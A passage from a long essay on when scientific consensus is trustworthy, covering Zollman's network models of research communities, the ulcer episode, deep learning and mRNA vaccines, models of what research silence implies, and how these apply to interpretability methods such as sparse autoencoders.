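With full sharing, every clinic thinks A is probably better and switches to it. Nobody gives B to another patient, so the beliefs in the fourth column never change, and the clinics never discover their mistake, however many patients they treat. This doesn't take extraordinary bad luck, since a drug with a 60 percent success rate will work for 19 or fewer of 40 patients about 7 percent of the time.

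When clinics share results only with their neighbours, South keeps using B. If six of its next ten patients recover, which is the average result, East and West both return to 60 percent and start using B again. If their results are also average, North returns to 55 percent a round later, and all four clinics are using the better drug.

### Slower communication and stubborn beliefs

Zollman simulated communities of scientists who shared results through different networks. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring plus one scientist in the middle who is connected to everybody. The better of the two options had a success rate of 0.501, and the other had a rate of 0.5 or close to it. Each scientist ran 1,000 trials per round.

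The ring was the most reliable, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten scientists, the community ends up with the better option about 89 percent of the time in a complete network and about 97 percent in a ring. When Zollman tested every possible network of up to six scientists, networks with more connections were on average less reliable but faster.

In 2010 he extended the model so that scientists are unsure about both options and can be more or less stubborn. Each scientist's opinion of an option consists of two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which work like successes and failures already seen. The estimated success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and after $s$ successes in $n$ new trials it becomes

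$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

After seeing eight successes in twelve trials, a scientist who starts with a belief equivalent to 4 successes and 4 failures raises their estimate of the success rate from 50 to 60 percent, while one who starts with the equivalent of 40 and 40 raises it only to 52 percent.

In the early simulations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were at most 4, so the first round of results outweighed the scientists' initial beliefs. Zollman then allowed values in the thousands, as if some scientists had already seen thousands of trials. The complete network became the most reliable of the three, because a run of bad luck no longer changed everyone's mind, and the scientists who stuck with the unpopular option kept producing results that everyone could see.

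Limited communication and stubbornness each helped alone, but together they did harm. The ring became worse when its members were stubborn, because stubborn people who hear from only two colleagues get too little evidence to change their minds. Many of these communities still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period in which it keeps testing several options before settling on one. This period should last long enough for unlucky results to average out, but it should end. Ulcer research, for example, no longer needs half its researchers working on the theory that acid is the sole cause.

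### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock and colleagues suspected that the result depended on the better option's success rate being so close to 0.5 (it was 0.501), and ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many combinations of settings. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525 and above.

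This is because larger differences take less data to detect. At the usual significance threshold and 80 percent power, it takes about two million trials to distinguish a success rate of 50.1 percent from one of 50 percent, but only about 3,100 to distinguish 52.5 percent from 50 percent. Ten scientists can run 3,100 trials in the first round, so they rarely make the mistake that the ring helps prevent.

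The effect also shrank as communities grew. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 0.501, scientists in the complete network reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and those in the ring 100 percent. But scientists in the ring, who communicated less, took about a hundred times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds instead of 20. The ring's advantage was larger when scientists collected less data per round, since small batches mislead more often.

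So limiting communication helps only when the options are nearly equal, the community is small and data are scarce. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by hiding data from people. They would prefer scientists who are more stubborn or more willing to explore, or a rule about how much evidence a community needs before it drops a theory. In their 2016 preprint, they called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they say only that the results should lower our confidence that the effect is common in real science.

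Zollman has largely accepted the point. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a review of the field, he cites their work and says that the value of diversity "depends critically" on how difficult the problem is. He also describes experiments in which groups searched for the best of many possible solutions and sometimes did better when members could see less of one another's work. Rosenstock and colleagues mention one such experiment, in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches.

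Rosenstock and colleagues agree that transient diversity mattered in all the models they examined, but they dispute how often a community needs to restrict communication to get it. We don't know how many real research problems are hard in the relevant sense. Recognizing a drug that cures nearly everyone is easy, but choosing between two interpretability methods that differ by a point or two on a noisy benchmark may be hard, especially if only a few groups compare them.

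### What later models add

Several later models suggest that a little exploration is enough. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 12 scientists who could also average their opinions with everyone else's after each round. When scientists always tested their favourite option, averaging made the group significantly less reliable, because its members all ended up with the same favourite. When each scientist tried the other option in 0.5 percent of rounds, groups that averaged did as well as groups that didn't. A community may therefore be able to agree on which option is best without much danger, as long as someone occasionally tests the others.

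Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on premature agreement, including the size of the community, the strength of people's initial beliefs and weak ties between groups. They found that reducing the number of connections is only one way to improve accuracy, and that greater accuracy often requires a lot of resources. A later section discusses the policy question of how a field might provide those resources.

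The right answer may also change over time, for example when better tools become available. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) models this case. If conditions change fast enough, a community in which information always travels quickly does only a little better in the long run than people who choose at random, because everyone uses the same option and nobody notices when another becomes better. The best networks had a large, closely connected core and some smaller communities that made different choices and communicated slowly with the core.

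In all of these models, people learn about an option mainly by choosing it. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), simulated scientists instead keep receiving measurements whichever theory they prefer. They compare two eighteenth-century theories of burning. One predicts that a burning substance gets lighter because it releases something called phlogiston, and the other predicts that it gets heavier because it takes up oxygen. When the researchers changed the measurements to favour oxygen, a fully connected community that had settled on phlogiston became uncertain for a time and then switched.

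More communication even helped in one of their experiments. Half the scientists tracked mass and half tracked the uptake of gas, which didn't distinguish the theories. When the two groups shared only each theory's predictions, those who tracked gas favoured phlogiston. When the groups also shared their confidence in each theory, both favoured oxygen. This fits Zollman's explanation of the trap, which requires that evidence about an option stops when people abandon it. If the evidence keeps arriving, a community can settle early and still correct itself.

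### Whether ulcer researchers settled too early

Zollman used the ulcer story to illustrate the model, and many philosophers have repeated it. Historians of the episode have since questioned his claims that researchers had good reason to drop the bacterial hypothesis and that Palmer's study made them do it.

Šešelja and Straßer dispute that they had good reason. They argue that the hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because the main objections could be answered and researchers had plenty left to work on. Silver staining was already routine in research on syphilis, another disease caused by spiral bacteria. In a 1940 paper that Palmer cited, Freedberg and Barron reported finding spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable.

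This reverses the lesson Zollman drew. If more gastroenterologists had known about the warning, Palmer's result would have carried less weight. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that information didn't spread enough in this case, though they say other factors need study before anyone can be sure. When more people read a mistaken result, more people might also spot the mistake. The model leaves this out because its scientists get misleading results only by chance, not from a bad method.

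Radomski and colleagues dispute that Palmer's study was the cause, because researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer looked for bacteria. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer published, and analysed 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. In contrast, 145 used the word "acid" or a word containing it.

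They suggest several reasons for the earlier decline:

- Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't replicate their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection came from around the mouth and recommended removing infected tissue there, a treatment that proved dangerous and impractical.
- Surgery to reduce acid, introduced in 1943, seemed to work.
- Many doctors believed that ulcers came from stress or a particular kind of personality, and a surge of cases among soldiers in the Second World War seemed to support them.
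- Medicine in general was moving away from explaining each disease by a single cause, so researchers weren't simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

The study covers only papers in English, mostly from the United States, and PubMed's records for the period are patchy. An automatic system had assigned the subject labels for 80 of the 186 search results, so the search may have missed some relevant papers. Citation data for those years were too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. But four papers out of 162 is so few that these gaps probably don't change the conclusion. Palmer may have discouraged the few who were still interested, but there was no lively debate in these journals for him to end.

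Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a better example. Such an example would need a community that pursued the right theory and then dropped it mainly because a misleading result spread too widely. Usually some researchers object to such a result, and the community stays divided. Without a clear historical case, the claim that too much communication misleads scientists rests on simulations and a few experiments with volunteers.

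The ulcer case still matters for judging a consensus, even if this one wasn't a response to Palmer. Gastroenterologists agreed for decades that bacteria didn't cause ulcers, but the consensus was premature because hardly any of them had tested the idea with a method that could have shown otherwise. Some of the early doubts were reasonable responses to failed replications, but those failures were evidence against particular microbes, not against one that nobody had yet tried to grow or treat.

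### Reading a consensus

We can use the 2007 model to calculate how much an outsider learns from seeing every doctor use drug A. If B is worse, the doctors who try it find out, and nearly every simulation ends with A. If B is better, ten doctors who share all their results still end up with A about 11 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for "A is better" is therefore about 1/0.11, or 9. When the doctors are connected in a ring, they wrongly end up with A about 3 percent of the time, so the ratio is about 33.

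With a hundred doctors sharing results from the start, the ratio is about 110, because many more patients receive B before anyone gives up on it. If ninety newcomers instead join ten doctors who have already dropped B, and accept their judgement, the ratio stays at 9. As in an information cascade, people who join after the decision add no evidence on whether it was right. The reason is different here, because everyone publishes all their results but the newcomers' results aren't about B.

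Unanimous use of drug B would be much stronger evidence in its favour. Doctors who use B keep learning about it, so they would eventually notice if it were worse. So a consensus for a new option that people are still testing deserves more trust than a consensus for returning to the familiar one.

When the quality of both options is uncertain, as in the 2010 version, heavy use of the popular one tells us how good it is but not whether the other is better. The uncertainty in the difference between two measured success rates is roughly

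$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

where $p$ is an option's success rate and $n$ is the number of trials. Suppose both rates are near 50 percent, and a field has tried A 10,000 times and B 20 times. The standard error is 11.2 percentage points. Another 990,000 trials of A leave it at 11.2, while another 20 trials of B reduce it to 7.9. A consensus for A is informative about B only if researchers tried B long enough before they abandoned it.

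An outsider should therefore ask about the option that lost: how many groups tried it, when they stopped, and whether their methods could have detected a success. Palmer's study had plenty of patients, but its methods could not have detected a success. Interpretability researchers' low ratings of neurons in 2023 raise a similar doubt, because the field mostly didn't repeat the ratings as its tools improved. It is a good sign if a few competent people still test the unpopular option and report what they find, because they can give the field new evidence.

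Even a long trial can mislead if an option gets better as people work on it. In Zollman's models each option has a fixed success rate, though Zollman acknowledges that one success with a real theory may open the way to others. An option that needs years of development will look poor in its early trials, and if everyone leaves then, their departure is weak evidence of how good it could have become. The models also let scientists switch freely, whereas real researchers may have built a career on one method.

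## Neural networks, mRNA vaccines and what silence means after much effort

Neural networks once looked like a failed approach. They were already in disrepute when Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work on them in 1972, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. Interest revived in the 1980s, when several groups found an efficient way to train networks with more than one layer. But networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that the idea was hopeless. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, explains in its 2017 reprint that deep networks had failed because they needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had at the time.

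In Communications of the ACM, the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik recalls a joke from the 1990s and 2000s that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances of acceptance at the conference now called NeurIPS. A few "true believers" carried on, including Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Malik was a sceptic, and told Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used.

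### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Hinton's group got such a result in 2012, in an annual contest using the ImageNet photograph collection. Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the systems then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A system made an error if the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. The organisers withheld the correct answers for the test photographs, so nobody could tune a system to them.

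Systems that relied on hand-designed image features won the contest in 2010 and 2011 with error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). In 2012 the best system of this kind had an error rate of 26.2 percent. The only neural network in the contest that year, from Hinton's group, had an error rate of 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent with extra training images. There were so many test photographs that luck could shift a score by only a fraction of a point.

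The field then concentrated very quickly on deep neural networks. The contest had attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined, but 24 entered in 2013, and the vast majority used deep neural networks. The best error rate fell to 11.7 percent that year and by almost half in 2014.

These newcomers were following a leader, but they also added evidence, because each team got its own score on answers it couldn't see. Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task in 2013, nine beat the previous year's winning error rate of 16.4 percent, and 16 beat the best hand-designed system of 2012. If the original result had been a fluke, most of these entries would have done badly. Malik remembers that people who saw the 2012 result were impressed but doubted whether others could repeat it or extend it to harder tasks, such as locating objects in a picture. Sceptics and believers both tested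 this, and within a year or two the evidence was clear.

In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) think this account is too simple. Schmidhuber's team had won four computer-vision competitions with neural networks in the 16 months before the ImageNet result, with far less effect. They argue that ImageNet also changed what researchers counted as success. ImageNet had about 1.5 million images in 2010, while an established rival contest had fewer than 20,000, and deep networks do best with plenty of data and computing power. Someone who cared more about privacy or energy use might have chosen a contest that suited other methods.

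This means the result proved only that deep networks are better at recognising images when there is a lot of data, but it doesn't make the result less reliable. Many researchers also assumed that a system that did well on ImageNet would do well on other vision tasks. Dotan and Milli cite a 2019 paper which pointed out that nobody had tested this systematically.

### The mRNA vaccine trials

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine uses mRNA wrapped in fat to deliver instructions for making part of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. According to *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024), scientists first proposed using mRNA this way in the late 1980s. Hundreds of them worked on it for decades, so it had more supporters than neural networks did, but hopes were fading and many scientists had come to regard mRNA as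 too unreliable for drugs or vaccines.

*Safety and efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine* reports on the 2020 Pfizer-BioNTech trial, in which 43,448 people received injections of either the vaccine or a placebo, assigned at random. In the vaccine group, 8 people developed Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose, compared with 162 in the placebo group. The two groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about $1 - 8/162$, or 95 percent, with a plausible range of 90.3 to 97.6 percent. If the vaccine had done nothing, each of the 170 cases would have been equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance of a split at least this favourable to the vaccine would have been about one in $10^{38}$.

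After a result like that, an outsider can learn little more from how many companies adopt mRNA. But the trial tested one vaccine against one disease, so companies using mRNA for other diseases need their own trials.

Both stories are well known because the minority turned out to be right. People rarely write histories of methods that a few researchers pursued for decades without success, so these two cases don't show that stubborn minorities are usually right. They do raise the question of what outsiders should have believed beforehand, when people had worked on an idea for years without a decisive result.

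### What no news is worth

Baccara and colleagues address this question with a model in which researchers choose between two fields, A and B. It resembles Zollman's bandit model, but its researchers can't change their minds:

1. Each field is either viable or not, and at the start A seems more likely to be viable.
2. At any time, a researcher can join A, join B or keep waiting. Joining is permanent, because it takes years to specialise.
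3. After joining, a researcher's rewards depend on how likely everyone thinks it is that the field is viable.
4. News about a field arrives at random, and it comes faster when more people work there. One piece of news settles the matter.

Baccara and colleagues analyse two versions of their model. In the "bad news" version, only failures make news. Keller and Rady (2015), who developed an earlier model of this kind, give the example of lithium-ion batteries, which made headlines when they caused fires on Boeing's 787 but not when they worked safely. In the "good news" version, only breakthroughs make news, and Baccara and colleagues give mRNA and neural networks as examples. A new drug may go through both, since researchers first hope for a sign that it works and then watch for side effects.

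Let $L$ be the search effort in a field so far, measured as the number of pieces of news we would expect by now if the field is the kind that produces news. If 20 people work for five years and each would produce 0.02 pieces of news a year, $L$ is 2. If news in such a field arrives at random, the probability of seeing none by now is $e^{-L}$.

If only failures make news, a viable field is certain to stay silent, and a non-viable one stays silent with probability $e^{-L}$. The likelihood ratio of silence is

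$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{viable})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{not viable})} = \frac{1}{e^{-L}} = e^{L}$$

If only breakthroughs make news, the two probabilities change places and the ratio is $e^{-L}$. The same silence therefore moves an outsider who starts at 50 percent in opposite directions:

| Search effort $L$ without news | Belief if only failures make news | Belief if only breakthroughs make news |
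|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |

A method's popularity increases $L$, so silence about a popular method is stronger evidence. Whether it is evidence for or against the method depends on what kind of news the research could have produced. If only breakthroughs make news, a popular method that has had none is less likely to work than one that has also had none but that few people have tried. If only failures make news, the popular method is more likely to work. Silence still can't prove that it works, since, as *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024) notes, someone who can receive only bad news about a good project never learns for certain that it is good.

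Effort counts towards $L$ only if it could have produced a breakthrough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider in 2005 thought work on deep networks had an $L$ of 2, and so lowered their belief that the networks could work from 50 percent to 12 percent. If the small datasets and slow computers of the time had cut the chance of a breakthrough to a tenth of what the outsider assumed, $L$ was only 0.2 and the belief should have fallen only to 45 percent. The outsider's mistake is like trusting Palmer's result from 1,180 patients without asking whether the stain could show the bacterium.

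### One bandwagon or two surges

The first researchers to specialise always choose A, since it looks more promising. Suppose belief in A starts at 60 percent and belief in B at 50 percent, and A then has an $L$ of 1 without news while nobody works on B. If only failures make news, belief in A rises to 80 percent. If only breakthroughs make news, it falls to 36 percent, below the 50 percent for B.

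In the bad-news version, as long as A doesn't fail, each person who joins it makes it look better to the next. The only reason to wait is to see whether A fails. Unless it fails early enough, everyone ends up working on A instead of B. If researchers are patient, they join slowly at first and then faster.

This bandwagon differs from an information cascade because the growing confidence in A is justified. People working on A could expose a failure, so if they don't find one, that is evidence for A. But their work produces no evidence about B, which might have been just as good.

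In the good-news version, if researchers are patient enough, they all wait indefinitely for someone else's breakthrough. Otherwise, a group joins A immediately. If there are enough researchers, some hold back, and a second group joins B once silence has made A look worse than B. In the example, the two fields look equally promising when $L$ reaches $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4. Without news, the number of researchers in B never exceeds the number in A, and some may never join either.

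### Citations, deadlines and grants

Baccara and colleagues then change the researchers' incentives. The table shows what happens as long as no news arrives.

| Change | Only failures make news | Only breakthroughs make news |
|---|---|---|
| Much greater rewards, such as citations, for the first people in a field | Everyone joins A at once | Everyone joins A at once, or everyone waits |
| A deadline for choosing, such as a tenure decision | Anyone still waiting at the deadline joins A | Work on B becomes possible if everyone would otherwise have waited, and less likely if not |
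| Grants for A | Everyone joins A, sooner and faster | More people join A at the start |
| Grants for B | Everyone joins B if the grants are large enough, and otherwise A, more slowly | Modest grants make work on both fields more likely |

Surprisingly, the citation reward for being first does not draw people to B, the neglected field. The reward does make B more attractive once others have taken the early places in A. But it also means people lose more by waiting, so nobody holds back long enough to learn from the silence in A. Anyone who wants B's reward should take it immediately, and at that moment A offers the same reward and better prospects.

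This depends on the stark assumptions that the reward is large, goes only to the very first people to join, and doesn't shrink when they share it. Baccara and colleagues acknowledge that crowding could lead people to split between the fields from the start. Mandler's *Maximizing the value of science* (2011) uses a different model, in which scientists choose slight variations on existing work over new lines of research that would eventually be more valuable. In that model, competing for citations can reduce the problem, but doesn't necessarily do so.

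In the good-news version, a deadline can do harm because researchers turn to B only after A has produced no news for some time. In fields where some people would have moved to B anyway, a short deadline is worse than a long one. When only failures make news, none of the three changes leads researchers to explore both fields. Even a grant for B can at most send everyone to B instead of A.

### Which case fits interpretability

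The rush to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) arguably fits the bad-news version. Since an SAE nearly always yields some interpretable items, most positive papers were not really news, but a fair comparison that SAEs lost would have been. Outsiders heard of few such comparisons in 2024, while researchers kept joining the field. Opinion turned quickly after DeepMind published negative results in March 2025. The fit isn't perfect, because researchers in the model can't leave a field, whereas many SAE researchers did.

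But the silence of 2024 was much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of people working on SAEs. Many of them were trying to improve reconstruction error, and that work added little to $L$ because it could not have shown that SAEs were useless. Failures may also have gone unpublished. If a share $d$ of failures becomes public, the likelihood ratio of silence falls from $e^{L}$ to $e^{dL}$. If $L$ is 2 and one failure in five is published (an invented figure), an outsider who starts at 50 percent should move to 60 percent, not 88. If researchers publish no failures at all, the outsider should stay at 50. To an outsider, a method whose failures go unpublished therefore looks like one that keeps passing tests, and it can attract just as many researchers even if it hasn't passed them.

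Competitors who know that others hide bad results should take that into account. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) describes two rivals racing to invest in a risky project. When each keeps its findings private, each has to consider that the other may be holding back because it has found a problem, so both gather more evidence before investing.

Some interpretability researchers hope to monitor a model from the inside well enough to catch dangerous behaviour that other methods miss. A convincing demonstration would be easy to publish and hard to overlook, so if many people pursue a method for years and produce interesting findings but no such demonstration, confidence in the method should fall. Potts's complaint in August 2024 that SAEs had no record of successes to justify neglecting other approaches was an argument of this kind, and it didn't require any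 negative results.

Supporters can reply that $L$ is still small, because the field has few full-time researchers and its tools may be as immature as neural networks were in the 1990s. The reply is reasonable, but it applies to any method that hasn't worked yet. It is more convincing if supporters can name what is missing and show that results improve as they get more of it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton could do this in 2012, when their experiments suggested that faster processors and bigger datasets alone would improve their results.

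Most real methods can produce both kinds of news. Let $S$ be the number of decisive successes we would expect to have heard of by now if the method works, and $F$ the number of decisive failures if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

$$e^{F-S}$$

If $S$ is 0.5 and $F$ is 0.2, silence lowers a belief of 50 percent to 43 percent. If $S$ and $F$ are equal, silence leaves the belief unchanged. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018) finds the same for someone who divides their attention equally between two sources, each of which could reveal a different answer.

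In interpretability, the meaning of silence probably depends on the claim. For the claim that a method is useful for safety work, $S$ is likely to be larger than $F$, because companies and researchers have more reason to publicise a clear success than to write up a failure. Long silence should then lower an outsider's confidence. The premise that single neurons are unreadable was closer to the bad-news case, because only a finding that they were readable would have made news. But so few people were looking that $L$ was small, and years without such a finding should have raised confidence in the premise only slightly.

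Researchers have only recently begun testing neurons on safety tasks again, so the lack of a decisive success doesn't yet count for much. It will count against neurons if hundreds of people work on them for several years without one.

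## What separates the sound convergences from the unsound ones

Concentrating research on one approach has worked out well in some fields and badly in others. Genome-wide studies, deep neural networks and mRNA vaccines largely did what their supporters hoped. Candidate gene studies, brain imaging cluster tests with loose thresholds and the theory that acid is the root cause of ulcers did not. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fall somewhere in between.

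| Case | Did people join for independent reasons? | Could the usual tests have failed? | Did researchers try rivals and simple baselines? | Did they report negative results? | Did they test the shared premise? | What ended or confirmed the convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, 2023–2025 | A few did, most followed | Rarely | Rarely before 2025 | Rarely before 2025 | Barely before 2026 | Comparisons with linear probes weakened it |
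| Candidate genes for depression | Most followed early studies | Seldom, because analysis was flexible | Not until 2019 | Some, from 2005 | Partly in 2009, thoroughly in 2019 | A study of 620,000 people found no effect |
| Genome-wide studies | Most followed shared data and endorsements | Yes, the threshold was strict | Yes, candidate genes | Yes, the threshold allows for every test | Yes | Replication in new people confirmed it |
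| Cluster tests in brain imaging | Most used standard software | Too seldom at loose settings | Seldom | Unknown | Only on simulated data until 2015 | Scans of people with no task exposed the error |
| Acid theory of ulcers | Some did, because surgery and drugs worked | Yes for acid, no for bacteria | Hardly | Yes, but with a stain that missed the bacterium | No | A better stain and antibiotics overturned it |
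| Deep networks after 2012 | Most followed one result | Yes, organisers hid the answers | Yes, in the same contest | Yes, every entry got a score | Yes, for recognising images | Newcomers' scores confirmed it |
| mRNA vaccines | Unclear | Yes, in the 2020 trial | Yes, a placebo | The trial would have revealed a failure | Yes, for one disease | 8 cases against 162 confirmed it |

Sound and unsound convergences differ little in whether researchers joined for independent reasons. Most teams that took up deep networks in 2013 were following a single result, and geneticists moved to genome-wide studies for much the same social reasons that had drawn others to candidate genes. Independence still matters to an outsider who can judge a method only by researchers' choices. But once a field has a test that results can fail, researchers can use it to check everyone's work, including that of people who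 followed others.

Published negative results don't cleanly separate sound convergences from unsound ones either. Candidate-gene researchers published failures to replicate from 2005 onwards, but many of their colleagues carried on. In ulcer research, the best-known negative result was wrong. A good initial reason doesn't guarantee that a convergence is sound, since the serotonin transporter was a sensible gene to suspect. A sudden rush isn't necessarily a bad sign. Vision researchers were right to switch to deep networks, which they did within about a year, while the unsound work on candidate genes lasted more than twenty years.

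The columns on failable tests, rivals and premises separate the sound cases from the unsound ones better. In the three successes, the method could have failed the usual test, an alternative faced the same test, and the results bore on the shared premise. These columns overlap a great deal. For example, a contest with hidden answers both gives a method the chance to fail and compares it with its rivals. So the table supports one condition, that researchers regularly ran tests they would probably have failed if they were wrong, and that outsiders could see the results.

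### How much weight the comparison can bear

We can't estimate from these seven cases how often concentration is a good sign, because they are well known for their striking outcomes, such as a Nobel Prize or a famous failure. Few people write the history of a popular method that turned out to be moderately useful. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to list every method that took up, say, half of a field's effort in some past year, regardless of how it turned out, and then check how each one did.

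A rule can also fit so few cases by luck. Suppose a condition is unrelated to success and has an even chance of holding in each of the six cases other than SAEs, whose outcome is mixed. The chance that it holds in all three successes and none of the three failures is 1 in 64. With five such conditions, the chance that at least one fits this way is about 8 percent. The real risk is higher, because anyone filling in the table already knows how each case turned out and can settle a doubtful entry to match.

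The condition about failable tests has support from outside the table, however, because it follows from the definition of the likelihood ratio.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks what best explains agreement among experts. The best explanation is not always knowledge. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on the subject. Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when the experts share standards of evidence, varied lines of evidence seem to agree, and the experts are socially diverse.

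These conditions are reasonable, but research on candidate genes shows how varied evidence can mislead. Studies of mice, monkeys and human brain scans all seemed to support the link between 5-HTTLPR and stress. Varied evidence helps much less if researchers can easily get a positive result from each kind.

### The no-alternatives argument

The best case for trusting a dominant idea comes from philosophers of physics, who have to deal with theories that nobody can yet test directly. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, suppose that scientists have looked long and hard for a rival to a theory and have found none that fits the same data and meets the same theoretical requirements. They argue that this failure is evidence for the theory, in these steps:

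1. A search is more likely to find nothing if few rivals exist.
2. Scientists have no perfect way to pick the right theory from several that fit the data. The theory they have is therefore more likely to be right if few rivals exist.
3. A failed search raises the probability that few rivals exist, and so it raises the probability that the theory is right.

"Right" here means that the theory agrees with all past and future observations. To prove that the argument works, Dawid and his co-authors make five assumptions:

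- Once we know how many rivals exist, the failed search tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
- The number of rivals is independent of how difficult the problem is.
- Extra rivals never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
- Extra rivals never make the theory more likely to be right.
- For at least two numbers of rivals that we consider possible, the smaller number makes both the failed search and the theory strictly more likely.

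Let $T$ be the claim that the theory is right and $F$ the failure to find a rival. Let $y_i$ be the probability that $i$ rivals exist, and $d_j$ the probability that the problem has difficulty $j$. Let $t_i$ be the probability that the theory is right if there are $i$ rivals, and $f_{ij}$ the probability of finding none of them at difficulty $j$. Then

$$P(T, F) - P(T)\,P(F) = \sum_{j}\sum_{i<k} d_j\, y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_{ij} - f_{kj})$$

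Since $i$ is always the smaller number of rivals, neither bracket can be negative. At least one term is positive, so the sum is positive and $F$ raises the probability of $T$. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, as long as they aren't certain of it. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg 2014) proves a more general version that doesn't need the assumption about difficulty.

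On Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger cite the Higgs particle as a success for this kind of reasoning. Physicists had been fairly sure since the mid-1980s that it existed, because no other model seemed to make particle physics consistent, and experiments at CERN eventually found it. Physicists trusted the general mechanism but had no particular confidence in any one of the detailed models built on it.

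The theorem establishes that a failed search counts in a theory's favour, but doesn't establish by how much. A failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals are equally likely to be few or many, and that the theory is right 60 percent of the time if they are few and 20 percent if they are many. Our starting belief in the theory is then 40 percent. The problem is equally likely to be manageable or very hard, and the chance of finding no rival is as follows:

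| | Few rivals exist | Many rivals exist |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable problem | 60% | 10% |
| Very hard problem | 95% | 85% |

When the search finds nothing, belief in the theory rises from 40 to 45 percent, and belief that the problem is very hard rises from 50 to 72 percent. Belief in the theory would have risen to 54 percent if we had known that the problem was manageable, but only to 41 percent if we had known that it was very hard.

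Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof assumes what it should establish. An empiricist who thinks only data can support a theory has no reason to accept that a theory's probability depends on how many rivals it has. He also offers a counterexample in which ruling out one of ten hypotheses makes some of the others less likely. The counterexample seems to fail because it counts the same information twice, adjusting first for the ruled-out hypothesis and then for a consequence of ruling it out.

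The more general objection has some force, but Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* gives a version of the argument that doesn't require counting rivals. If a theory is badly wrong, there is a better and very different one to find. Failing to find such a theory is therefore more likely if the current one is roughly right.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the effect is ever large. Menon has argued that it is significant only if we start with implausible beliefs about how many rivals a theory has. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a field whose theories have repeatedly passed later tests. He treats this track record as a separate argument, and adds a third, based on theories that unexpectedly explain something they weren't designed to explain.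 According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), significant support requires at least two of the three arguments. Interpretability is a young field with little track record of this kind.

### Whether anyone really looked

The argument works only if researchers have seriously looked for rival theories, and concentration leaves fewer of them to look. Suppose a field has 50 groups, and each group that looks for a rival has a 10 percent chance of finding one if there are many and a 2 percent chance if there are few. If 25 groups look and find nothing, that result is 8.4 times as likely if rivals are few than if they are many. With the same starting beliefs as before, confidence in the theory rises from 40 to 56 percent. If 45 groups work on the popular theory and only five look for rivals and find nothing, the result is only 1.5 times as likely if rivals are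 few, and confidence rises to 44 percent. In both cases, an outsider would hear that nobody has found an alternative.

Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, makes a broader criticism, drawing on his work on quantum gravity. He thinks a community never literally has only one candidate explanation. When scientists say there is no alternative, they usually mean that no rival is as well developed or meets all the requirements they have chosen. But a theory may be the best developed because the most people have worked on it. Saying there is no alternative then only reports the field's consensus, and repeating it strengthens that consensus without adding a reason for it. Oriti thinks scientists should respond to a lack of strong rivals by putting more work into building them.

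He also asks whether we should judge a research programme by its progress relative to the people, time and money it has received. That would be fairer to a neglected method, but it would require measuring both the progress and the resources.

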